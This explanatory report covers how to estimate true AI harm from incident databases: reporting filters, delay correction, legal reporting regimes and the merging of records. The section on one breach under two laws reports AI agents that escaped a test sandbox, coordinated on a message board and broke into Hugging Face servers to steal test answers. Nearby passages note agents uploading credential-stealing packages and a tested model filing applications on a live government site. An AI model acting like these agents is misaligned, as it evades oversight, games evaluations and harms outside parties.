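# Correcting AI Incident Databases for Under-Reporting and Reporting Delay

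## What AI incident databases record and what they leave out

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a scammer using a cloned voice to trick a mother out of her savings, and a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot made up. An event that could have led to harm but did not is called a hazard. These databases are modeled on those in aviation, where investigators keep shared files on crashes and near misses so that the industry does not repeat them. Researchers, journalists and officials also use AI incident databases to find out how much harm AI is doing and whether that harm is growing.

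The databases serve that purpose poorly if readers take their totals at face value. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited the same database's rising count beside the remark that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Harm may have risen by half, but the count would also have risen if people had used AI more, newspapers had run more stories about it, or the database's contributors had found more time to submit incidents. The counts for past years also change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart built on the same source, includes a warning that editors keep updating them.

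### The three main databases

Sean McGregor, an AI safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant found the first records by taking keywords from links that earlier collectors had gathered, searching Google for them and reading the promising results on the first three pages. Today anyone can submit a report. Most submissions are news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit what they come across in their reading; some run keyword alerts or searches. In *From Incidents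 to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each and that most submitters had sent one.

Human editors then decide which submissions to include. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five criteria. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence, and the system must have helped to cause the harm, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, benchmark failures and ordinary outages. A made-up citation is an incident if it appears in a court filing, but a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about a known event to the existing record.

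The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in the spring of 2026. By 21 September, the newest record on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, and its *Large language model developers* page shows that record numbers have since passed 1,780. The number of live records is probably a little lower than the highest record number, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

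The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) has a broader scope. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public-interest initiative, and staff and volunteers curate it by hand from public sources, mainly news. It can include controversies where nobody has established a harm, and cases involving plain automation that few people would call AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID.

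The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to sort news reports for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same occurrence into "events" and passes on the ones related to AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then read the individual articles, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones to catch duplicates. Articles can join an event for four days, and a later article will probably enter as a separate event.

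This method produces a far larger total. On 3 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,565 items, up from about 16,101 in late June, or roughly 22 more a day. The total includes hazards as well as incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, 5,312 of AIM's 14,530 items were hazards, more than a third. The items dated 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes, neither of which hurt anyone. The OECD accurately calls the site an "automated media discourse monitor", and notes there that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as their number has climbed.

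AIM is more than ten times the size of the AIID, mostly because the two use different definitions and methods. All three databases rely on press coverage, so they tend to miss incidents that the press doesn't report.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

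Some incidents reach a database easily. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hellobike struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and the city suspended the service. The harm in such a collision is obvious, and people quickly suspect the software because the car has no driver. Police, hospitals and the operator all have reasons to record the collision, and the suspension of a taxi service is newsworthy. The AIID's editors treat any collision of this kind as an incident without much debate, and they listed this one as number 1538.

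A city's software might wrongly score a woman as ineligible for housing aid. She gets a rejection letter that doesn't mention software. She may believe it, and if she suspects a mistake, she will probably blame a clerk. Privacy rules protect the record of her case, which stays in the agency's files unless she appeals and talks to a reporter. Years later, an auditor may show that the software refused thousands of eligible people. Her case still may not be counted, because the AIID classifies a study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases as an "issue", its term for a hazard or unresolved concern, and leaves issues out of the incident total.

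Large scandals of this type are recorded, but in compressed form. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not tell when the authorities began using the algorithm or when the harm ended. They also had to choose between one record for the whole scandal and a separate record for each family.

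The share of incidents that pass every filter is the product of the filters' pass rates. The rates below are invented, and each is the share of incidents that pass that filter among those that passed all the earlier ones.

| Filter | Robotaxi crash | Wrongly refused benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone notices the harm | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Attribution: someone connects it to AI | 0.98 | 0.20 |
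| Recording: a record exists and survives | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Scope: the event fits the definition | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| **All six** | **0.69** | **0.0017** |

About seven in ten crashes reach the database, compared with about one in 600 wrongful refusals. Six filters that each let through 80% of incidents would together let through only 26%, so the loss can be large even if no single filter is severe. The filters also distort the mix of records. If there were 1,000 crashes and 100,000 wrongful refusals, the database would hold about 691 crashes and 168 refusals, and a reader would think crashes were about four times as common.

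Real pass rates are mostly unknown, but one comparison suggests how low they can be. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two for 2024, both suicides. They then used OpenAI's published usage figures to estimate that chatbots responded in one of those ways in about 2.4 million conversations that year. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that an outsider could see, so the two figures do not measure quite the same event. But they differ by a factor of about a million, so the comparison would still suggest a low pass rate even if the estimate were much too high.

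### Why the filters hold back so much

Companies have more control over disclosure than over any other filter. They know more than anyone about how their systems fail, but they publish little of it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to liability. Under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, a plaintiff has to establish a harm. An engineer's frank account of how a product hurt someone helps the plaintiff do this, and the plaintiff's lawyers can demand it during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while some two thousand similar suits waited on the outcome. Many companies do keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes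 without being labelled as records of harm.

McGregor has spent eight years asking for such records, so this account is informed, but it does not measure how much liability matters compared with, say, fear of bad press. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new AIID incidents had drawn a public response from the developer or deployer since the database began tagging responses. Liability could explain this, but so could several other factors. Lawsuits can also add to the public record, since a victim who sues creates a public document, and Atherton and McGregor rank court filings among the best sources an editor can use. Governments fill little of the gap. McGregor argues that officials find it politically easier to collect security flaws than harms that might expose powerful firms to damages. Existing reporting laws cover only the most serious cases.

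Which incidents the AI Incident Database (AIID) records depends on what its editors and contributors choose to look for, as the editors acknowledge. The database added 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, cautions against reading such batches as a measure of how often harm occurred. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed fake election videos there, then searched back through the local press and found earlier cases that the international media had ignored.

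In their guide, Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent rich countries, the English-language press, and cases that are spectacular or involve famous firms. They say it may under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm from routine administration. They add that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that it has no incidents. The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA similarly says that its voluntary aviation reports cannot establish a total frequency or a stable trend. An analyst can use these statements to judge which way the records are skewed, but not by how much.

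### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count runs together: how much people use AI, how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how readily incidents come to be reported. A count taken today also depends on a fourth, because some records have yet to come in. Together they give:

**expected count on file = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting share × fraction already arrived**

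Exposure is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure times the second factor gives the number of real incidents. The reporting share is the proportion of those incidents that a list will ever record. A list is any source that holds some of the incidents, such as a database, a regulator's file or a set of court cases. The six filters together determine the reporting share. The last factor is the proportion of those eventual records that the list already contains on the day someone counts. The result is an "expected" count because chance moves the actual count a little above or below the product. The formula assumes one record per incident, so duplicates have to be merged first.

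Suppose, with invented figures, that robotaxis drive 200 million miles in a year and have five incidents per million miles, or 1,000 incidents. If 69% of these are eventually reported, and 60% of those reports have arrived by the time of counting, the database holds 414. The next year the cars drive 400 million miles and have four incidents per million miles, or 1,600 incidents. With the same percentages, the database holds 662 of them. The recorded count has risen by 60%, although incidents per mile have fallen by 20%.

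The same factors could explain the AIID's rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and the count alone does not show which of them changed. Use of AI may have grown by 55% with all else constant, or only the reporting share may have changed, for example from 10% to 15.5%. Reporting delay, by contrast, could make the rise look smaller than it was. If 95% of the eventual 2024 records but only 75% of the 2025 records had arrived when the AI Index took its figures, the completed counts would be about 245 and 483, a rise of 97%.

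It is safest to apply the formula to each kind of harm separately and then add the results. In the earlier example, 1,000 crashes and 100,000 wrongful refusals produced 859 records. If crashes double while the number of wrongful refusals and the filters for both harms stay the same, real incidents grow by 1%. Records grow by 80%, to 1,550, because crashes nearly always get noticed.

### Late records and missing records

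The last two factors both make a count too low, but they need separate corrections rather than one multiplier because the evidence for them comes from different sources.

Reporting delay is the time between an incident and its appearance in a database. The Zhuzhou crash happened on 6 December 2025 and was added to the AIID some time between May and July 2026, so even this easy case took at least about five months. Delayed incidents are eventually recorded, and the database's history shows how long that usually takes. Under-reporting is the shortfall from incidents that the database will never record, so its history gives no information about them.

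Suppose 1,000 incidents occur in a quarter, and a database will eventually record 400 of them but has only 100 on file when the quarter ends. If past quarters show that 25% of the eventual records arrive by that point, an analyst can correct for reporting delay by dividing 100 by 0.25 to get 400. This correction cannot account for the other 600 incidents, which never enter the database. Estimating them requires outside information, such as a second database that caught some of the same events or a source known to be nearly complete. Waiting will eventually show whether the estimate of 400 was right, but not how many incidents went unrecorded.

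Under-reporting and reporting delay also distort trends differently. Delay affects the most recent months most, so an uncorrected series tends to drop at the end and give a false impression of improvement. If the share of incidents that get reported stays constant, every period's count is too low by the same proportion and the percentage changes are unaffected. Under-reporting distorts the trend when that share changes, which can happen because of a new disclosure law, a wave of lawsuits, or one editor's interest in a particular country, such as Kosovo.

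Whether an incident counts as late or missing is partly a matter of convention. In October 2022 a Kansas television station reported that a police lieutenant had used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. The AIID's editors added the case in September 2026. For almost four years, an analyst could not have distinguished it from an incident that would never be added. Anyone who corrects for delay therefore has to choose a cutoff, such as two years, and treat incidents added later as unrecorded. With that cutoff, the Kansas case counts towards under-reporting even though it is now in the database.

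## Choosing what to estimate and which lists to use

Nobody can estimate the number of "all AI incidents", because the phrase doesn't specify which events to count. It could include a fatal crash, a fake celebrity endorsement and a chatbot's rude reply, so the total would depend mostly on the smallest harm the analyst chose to count. Every method for estimating missing records also estimates what fraction of a set of events a list has caught, which is meaningless unless the set has a boundary. The analyst therefore has to define the population first, by specifying the type of harm, the place, the period and the least serious event that counts. The definition should be clear enough that anyone who knew the full facts of a case could tell whether it belongs.

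Mengesha and colleagues offer SORT, a template for defining what to estimate, modelled on one that medical researchers use to frame clinical questions. Its four parts are the Subject (who or what is at risk), the Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the Risk event (the harm to count) and the Timeframe. The finished question takes the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" A city official who asks how many self-driving incidents there have been lately could use the template to make that question more specific.

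| Part | The official's question | A closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Self-driving" cars: robotaxis, or also private cars with driver assistance? | Robotaxis |
| Opportunity | Not stated | Driving on public roads in California with nobody at the wheel |
| Risk event | "Incidents": a death, a dented bumper, a car blocking a fire engine? | Collisions that send at least one person to hospital |
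| Timeframe | "Lately" | Each quarter of 2026, by date of crash |

The official's question is loose enough that two careful analysts could give totals that differ a hundredfold without either being wrong. The closed question has one right answer, but it excludes dented bumpers, deaths in Arizona and crashes of private cars. An official who also cares about Arizona can ask it again for that state.

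The risk event also determines the unit of counting, so an analyst has to decide in advance whether to count records, people or conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm and found 12 matching records for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two records, one summarising OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other summarising an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. The OECD's monitor, AIM, gave 77 matches for the same year, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

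A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenage suicides assisted by a language model. A search would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died and teenagers who survived an attempt. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question should be broader. But the press reports deaths far more readily than attempts, so if the question includes attempts, no single reporting share applies to the combined group.

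### Lists beyond the news databases

Once the question is settled, the analyst can look for lists that might help answer it. Besides the news-based databases, regulators, companies, courts and survey researchers all keep records of AI harm, each with its own criteria for inclusion.

The legal lists are new, and each is unlikely to include incidents from before its law applied. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act originally set Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Anyone planning to use Article 73 reports should confirm the start date for the relevant type of system.

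Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. New York's legislature replaced the first text of its RAISE Act, and the new version applies from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, no developer has had to file a report under the act.

The deadlines below come from SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack; the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate; and, for Article 73, the practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*.

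| List | What triggers an entry | Deadline | Open to the public? | Harms it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collision reports | A self-driving test car is in a collision that causes injury, death or property damage | 10 days | Yes | Crashes in other states; crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance |
| US road safety agency (NHTSA) crash reports | A sufficiently serious crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use just before | 5 days for the most serious; monthly for lesser driverless crashes | Yes, with redactions | Harm without a crash, such as a stalled robotaxi delaying an ambulance |
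| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device reports | A medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days in urgent cases | Yes | Harm from software that the FDA does not regulate as a device |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No | Harm from less capable models |
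| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest | No | Harm from systems outside the high-risk categories |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days | No; yearly totals from 2027 | Most harm short of death or injury; harm from smaller models |
| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours | No | As for SB 53 |
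| Companies' own disclosures | The company chooses to publish | None | Yes | Harm that the company has not noticed |
| Court cases | Someone sues, or a judge penalises misuse of AI | Limitation periods, often years | Mostly | Harm with no identifiable victim or defendant |
| Securities filings | A listed company judges that investors would care | Quarterly and yearly, with faster notices for certain events | Yes | Harm from organisations that file nothing |
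| Surveys | A researcher asks a sample of people | None | Usually results only | Deaths of the people surveyed; harm that victims don't know about |

Crash reports are the strongest of these lists. Mengesha and colleagues put them in their top tier of evidence, where an analyst can read a figure directly from the source, and California's are complete enough to measure press coverage against. But the number of reports also depends on the reporting rules. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a tow, so the rule change explains part of any fall in reports after that date.

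Device reports are harder to use. The FDA designed its reporting system for devices in general, so an analyst usually has to search by product name to find reports on those that contain AI. Many people also ask medical questions of products the FDA has never assessed. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 the agency had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Harm from a general chatbot's advice on depression would not normally appear in the FDA's files.

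### One breach under two laws

The laws aimed at AI developers use definitions so narrow that a serious event can meet one law's definition but not another's. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 of them found a message board that the agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

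OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, although the Act's own wording may not have required it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists the four outcomes that make an incident "serious": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the breach, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

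California received no mandatory report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". LawAI explains that theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category requires about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence.

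New York's definition also requires injury in cases of theft and loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so the breach probably would not have met that definition either.

A lack of reports under these laws is therefore weak evidence of safety. It could mean that nothing happened, that harmful events fell below the threshold, or that developers didn't comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The EU's list has gaps too. In May 2026 OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of software packages to the registry for the Ruby programming language, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office, and suggests that uncertainty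 about the definition may be partly why.

Developers also can't report incidents they can't observe. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer see what people do with the model. They add that a threshold based on computing power, which both state laws use, is a poor guide to the risk from AI agents, since much of that risk depends on an agent's autonomy and tools. A scam run with a small model on someone's own computer falls outside both states' mandatory reporting.

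Even a complete set of reports would be hard to use. EU authorities have no duty to publish or pool the reports they receive. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year. A total may give a minimum number of events, but nobody can match it against another list because it doesn't identify the events it counts.

The definitions may soon widen. In November 2026 California's government recommended broader incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wolffe reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an executive order to prepare state agencies for them (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026). SB 53 itself has not changed. If the legislature lowers the threshold,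 California's count will jump even if AI causes no more harm than before.

The new reports may also include hazards. LawAI wants developers to report near misses, and federal agencies have already taken steps in that direction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An analyst counting harm would have to remove the harmless cases first.

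### What companies disclose

Companies sometimes publish incidents that no law obliges them to reveal. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Such accounts can be detailed, and the public might never have learned of the events otherwise. But each company decides what to look for and what to release, so a rise in disclosures may reflect a more thorough search of the company's logs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found similar problems in US healthcare, where voluntary reporting had led to missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare.

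Securities filings look more promising because the law requires them. Every US public company must file an annual report, the 10-K, which anyone can read online. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete statements can lead to enforcement, lawsuits or criminal charges. But companies need to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which excludes most harm to other people.

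Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured how many AI incidents are missing from companies' securities filings. They merged the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, then collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents they had a company's filings from both before and after the event, and companies reported 33 of these incidents (1.7%). They cite a similar study by Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), which found a disclosure specific to the incident in 1.3% of cases.

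Filings mention AI risks much more often than this. About half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company had named as a risk by its next filing. The share was 67% for system failures, such as a chatbot giving false information, and 2% for harm to society at large, such as disinformation. But a risk warning doesn't record that an incident happened, so an analyst who wants a list of incidents can use only the 33. The 1.7% is also a share of incidents already in the news-based databases, so it gives no information about events that only the companies know of.

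Most incidents could not have appeared in these filings, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which is privately held, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The set of companies that must file also changes. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. If it goes ahead, its regular reports will join the list, and any trend that spans that change will need adjusting.

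### Court cases and surveys

A lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm and can name someone to sue. Allmendinger and colleagues note that disinformation harms the public at large, so it rarely gives any one person a claim. Court records work better for deaths, and families have filed wrongful death suits against chatbot companies. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and the parties may settle before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed. Invented citations in court filings are unusual because the harm happens in court, so the judge who discovers it often creates the record.

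Surveys can find harms that nobody reports. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms common enough to detect in the general population, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. They also recommend surveys, along with data from platform companies, for harms too private or diffuse for individual reports. A survey avoids most of the filters between a harm and a public record, but the victim still has to know what happened. Because surveys tend to produce a percentage without names or dates, they can help check a total but can't identify incidents that two lists share.

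### Which lists to keep

Only lists that could have held the target event are suitable. Among those, lists whose records arise in different ways are preferable.

Lists that draw on the same sources, such as the press-based AIID and AIM, tend to miss the same incidents. The DMV and NHTSA files also overlap heavily, because the same company may report the same crash to each. This overlap makes each list look more complete than it is, a problem known as list dependence. For the robotaxi question, a company's crash reports and hospital records would make a better pair, because companies and hospitals learn of injuries in different ways.

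Aviation shows how much a different kind of reporter can add. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

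Breaking the other part of the rule can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose California has 1,000 serious crashes, 200 involving robotaxis and 800 involving private cars with driver assistance. The DMV's file includes all 200 robotaxi crashes and cannot include any of the others. The press covers 80 of the robotaxi crashes and 40 of the others. Of these 120 crashes, 80 are also in the DMV's file, so the file seems to hold two thirds of all crashes. Dividing 200 by two thirds gives an estimate of 300, less than a third of the true number.

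If the analyst estimates only robotaxi crashes, all 80 press cases appear in the DMV's file and the estimate is 200, which is correct. The 800 driver-assistance crashes need a separate estimate from lists that could have included them, such as NHTSA's reports and police records.

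## Dating, merging and matching incident records

The totals of different incident lists can't be compared directly, because an entry in one list may stand for something different from an entry in another. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) aim for one entry per event, while the OECD's software creates an AIM entry for each burst of news coverage. Both lists also contain entries that each cover many harms. The lists date their entries by different rules too, so one event can fall in two different years. An analyst therefore has to choose a unit of counting and a kind of date before deciding which records in different lists describe the same incident (record linkage).

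### What one entry stands for

In a hypothetical case, a teenager dies in March after months of talking to a chatbot, the family sues in October, and the company settles the following January. Newspapers publish 40 articles. Contributors submit three of them to the AIID, where each becomes a "report", the database's word for any source document that editors attach to an incident. The editors create one incident ID, a numbered record of the event, and date it to March. In AIM the same death will probably become three entries, for March, October and January, because the OECD's software stops adding articles to an entry after four days.

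Counting reports as incidents would greatly inflate the total. The copy of the AIID that Mengesha and colleagues used held 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, nearly five per incident.

An entry can also stand for far more than one harm. Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm, six describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave testers harmful answers. The other three are composite stories, which cover a pattern instead of a single event. One is a warning from the American Psychological Association. The other two, on OpenAI's users and on chatbot personas, account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Mengesha and colleagues reached that total by having a language model estimate the lowest and highest number of harms each entry could stand for, then adding up the estimates.

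The choice of unit largely determines how fast the problem seems to be growing. These are the matches that Mengesha and colleagues found for the same question in the same two years:

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID entries about an individual case | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms assessed from AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | over 5,000 times |
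| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| People harmed in those AIM cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

The counts of individual cases are too small to establish a trend, but they at least compare like with like.

Composite stories are a bigger problem in AIM. Mengesha and colleagues found that its filters let through trend pieces, explanations of a pattern and accounts of possible vulnerabilities. An analyst should mark these entries and exclude them from both the incident count and the matching, but keep any figures in them as evidence of scale. Linking a trend piece in AIM to a single death in the AIID would make the two lists seem to share an incident that AIM may never have recorded separately.

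The AIID's editors sometimes group events on purpose. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the "variant", a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. They expected generative AI to sharply increase the number of incidents. Editors can file a variant under the known incident, so a real event can add nothing to the incident total.

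Grouping can also inflate the total. Under the current guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors may record a coordinated campaign as one incident and create a separate incident for an event within it that has its own date, victim or consequences. Paeth and colleagues mention one record on Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine and another on a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. They also mention a record on a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, some of which may have their own records. To avoid counting the same event twice, an analyst has to keep either the broad record or the narrow ones.

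### Which date an entry carries

An incident has at least four dates: when the harm began, when the press first reported it, when someone submitted it to a database, and when the database published it. A long gap before the first press report means that the harm stayed hidden. Any long delay after that means that contributors or editors were slow to act. None of the three databases lists all four dates in its entries.

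| Database | Date on the entry | Other useful dates | What the dates permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The event, if editors can date it; otherwise a substitute, such as a lawsuit or press report | For each report, when the source published it and when someone retrieved the text | Counts by date of harm, after a check for substitutes; estimates of how long reports took to arrive |
| AIAAIC | The occurrence, given only to the month or year | Publication dates of the news reports it cites | Counts by year, and by month for some records |
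| AIM | Publication of a news report | Publication dates of the other articles in the entry | Counts of news coverage by day |

The AIID's incident date is the most useful of these, but it is easy to misread. Atherton and McGregor's guide lists six options in order of preference, from the date of the harmful event down to the publication date of the article on which the editors based the record. If an editor had to use the publication date, the delay between the harm and the press report will appear to be zero, even if the harm had been going on for years. They ask editors to explain some substitute dates in a note, but notes are generally optional. An analyst measuring delays should therefore exclude records whose incident date equals the publication date of their earliest report, unless the text confirms that the press covered the event on the day it happened.

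Finding out when a record entered the AIID takes more work. The text's retrieval date should be close to its submission date, and editors sometimes note when they created the incident ID. Anyone can also download dated copies of the whole database and compare them to see when each record first appeared. AIM only allows downloads of up to 100 results at a time, so an analyst who wants a history of it has to start saving copies now.

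AIM's dates are weak evidence of when harm happened. One entry, about Meta's collection of data on users under 18 for its advertising systems, is dated 16 November 2021, but its summary describes a practice already under way. The OECD's software also processes events one to four days after they appear in the news, so delays measured from AIM's dates will look like a few days however long the harm went unnoticed.

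Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' securities filings. They had a language model search each record and its articles for the missing date on which the harm began. This produced a start date for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, and they used the database's own date for the rest. The choice of date changed the result for 106 of the 1,036 incidents in the comparison that had a start date. In those 106, the company seemed to have disclosed the type of risk before the database's date but not before the harm began.

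Imprecise dates can also distort a trend. When Allmendinger and colleagues knew only the month an incident started, they used the first of that month, and when they knew only the year, they used 1 January. They point out that this inflates the count for every first quarter. An analyst working by quarter could spread the incidents with no known month evenly over the year, or leave them out and report how many there were.

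### Linking the three databases

Allmendinger and colleagues merged copies of the three databases from early September 2026 in six steps, as part of a corpus called DISC.

1. **Pool.** They joined records that shared an AIID number or the web address of an article.
2. **Screen.** For each AIM event that no AIID or AIAAIC record covered, a language model checked whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had helped to cause it. They dropped the events that failed.
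3. **Cluster.** They gathered records with similar titles and summaries whose dates lay within 45 days of each other.
4. **Split.** The model read the titles, dates and summaries in each cluster and divided them into groups, one per incident. A later lawsuit or investigation belonged with the original event.
5. **Recheck.** The model could not merge two AIID or AIAAIC records during the split, because human editors had already judged those to be separate entries. It compared such records in pairs instead, if their texts were similar enough. It also compared groups that the clustering might have cut in two. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, it judged the pair twice more without seeing the first verdict, and the majority decided.
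6. **Name.** Each incident took the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record, or of its earliest record if it had neither.

The clustering uses a standard measure of text similarity. Each word in a record gets a weight, which is higher if few other records contain the word, so "ambulance" counts for more than "AI". For each word that two records share, the measure multiplies the word's weights in the two records. The sum of these products is then divided by the product of the records' lengths, where a record's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1.

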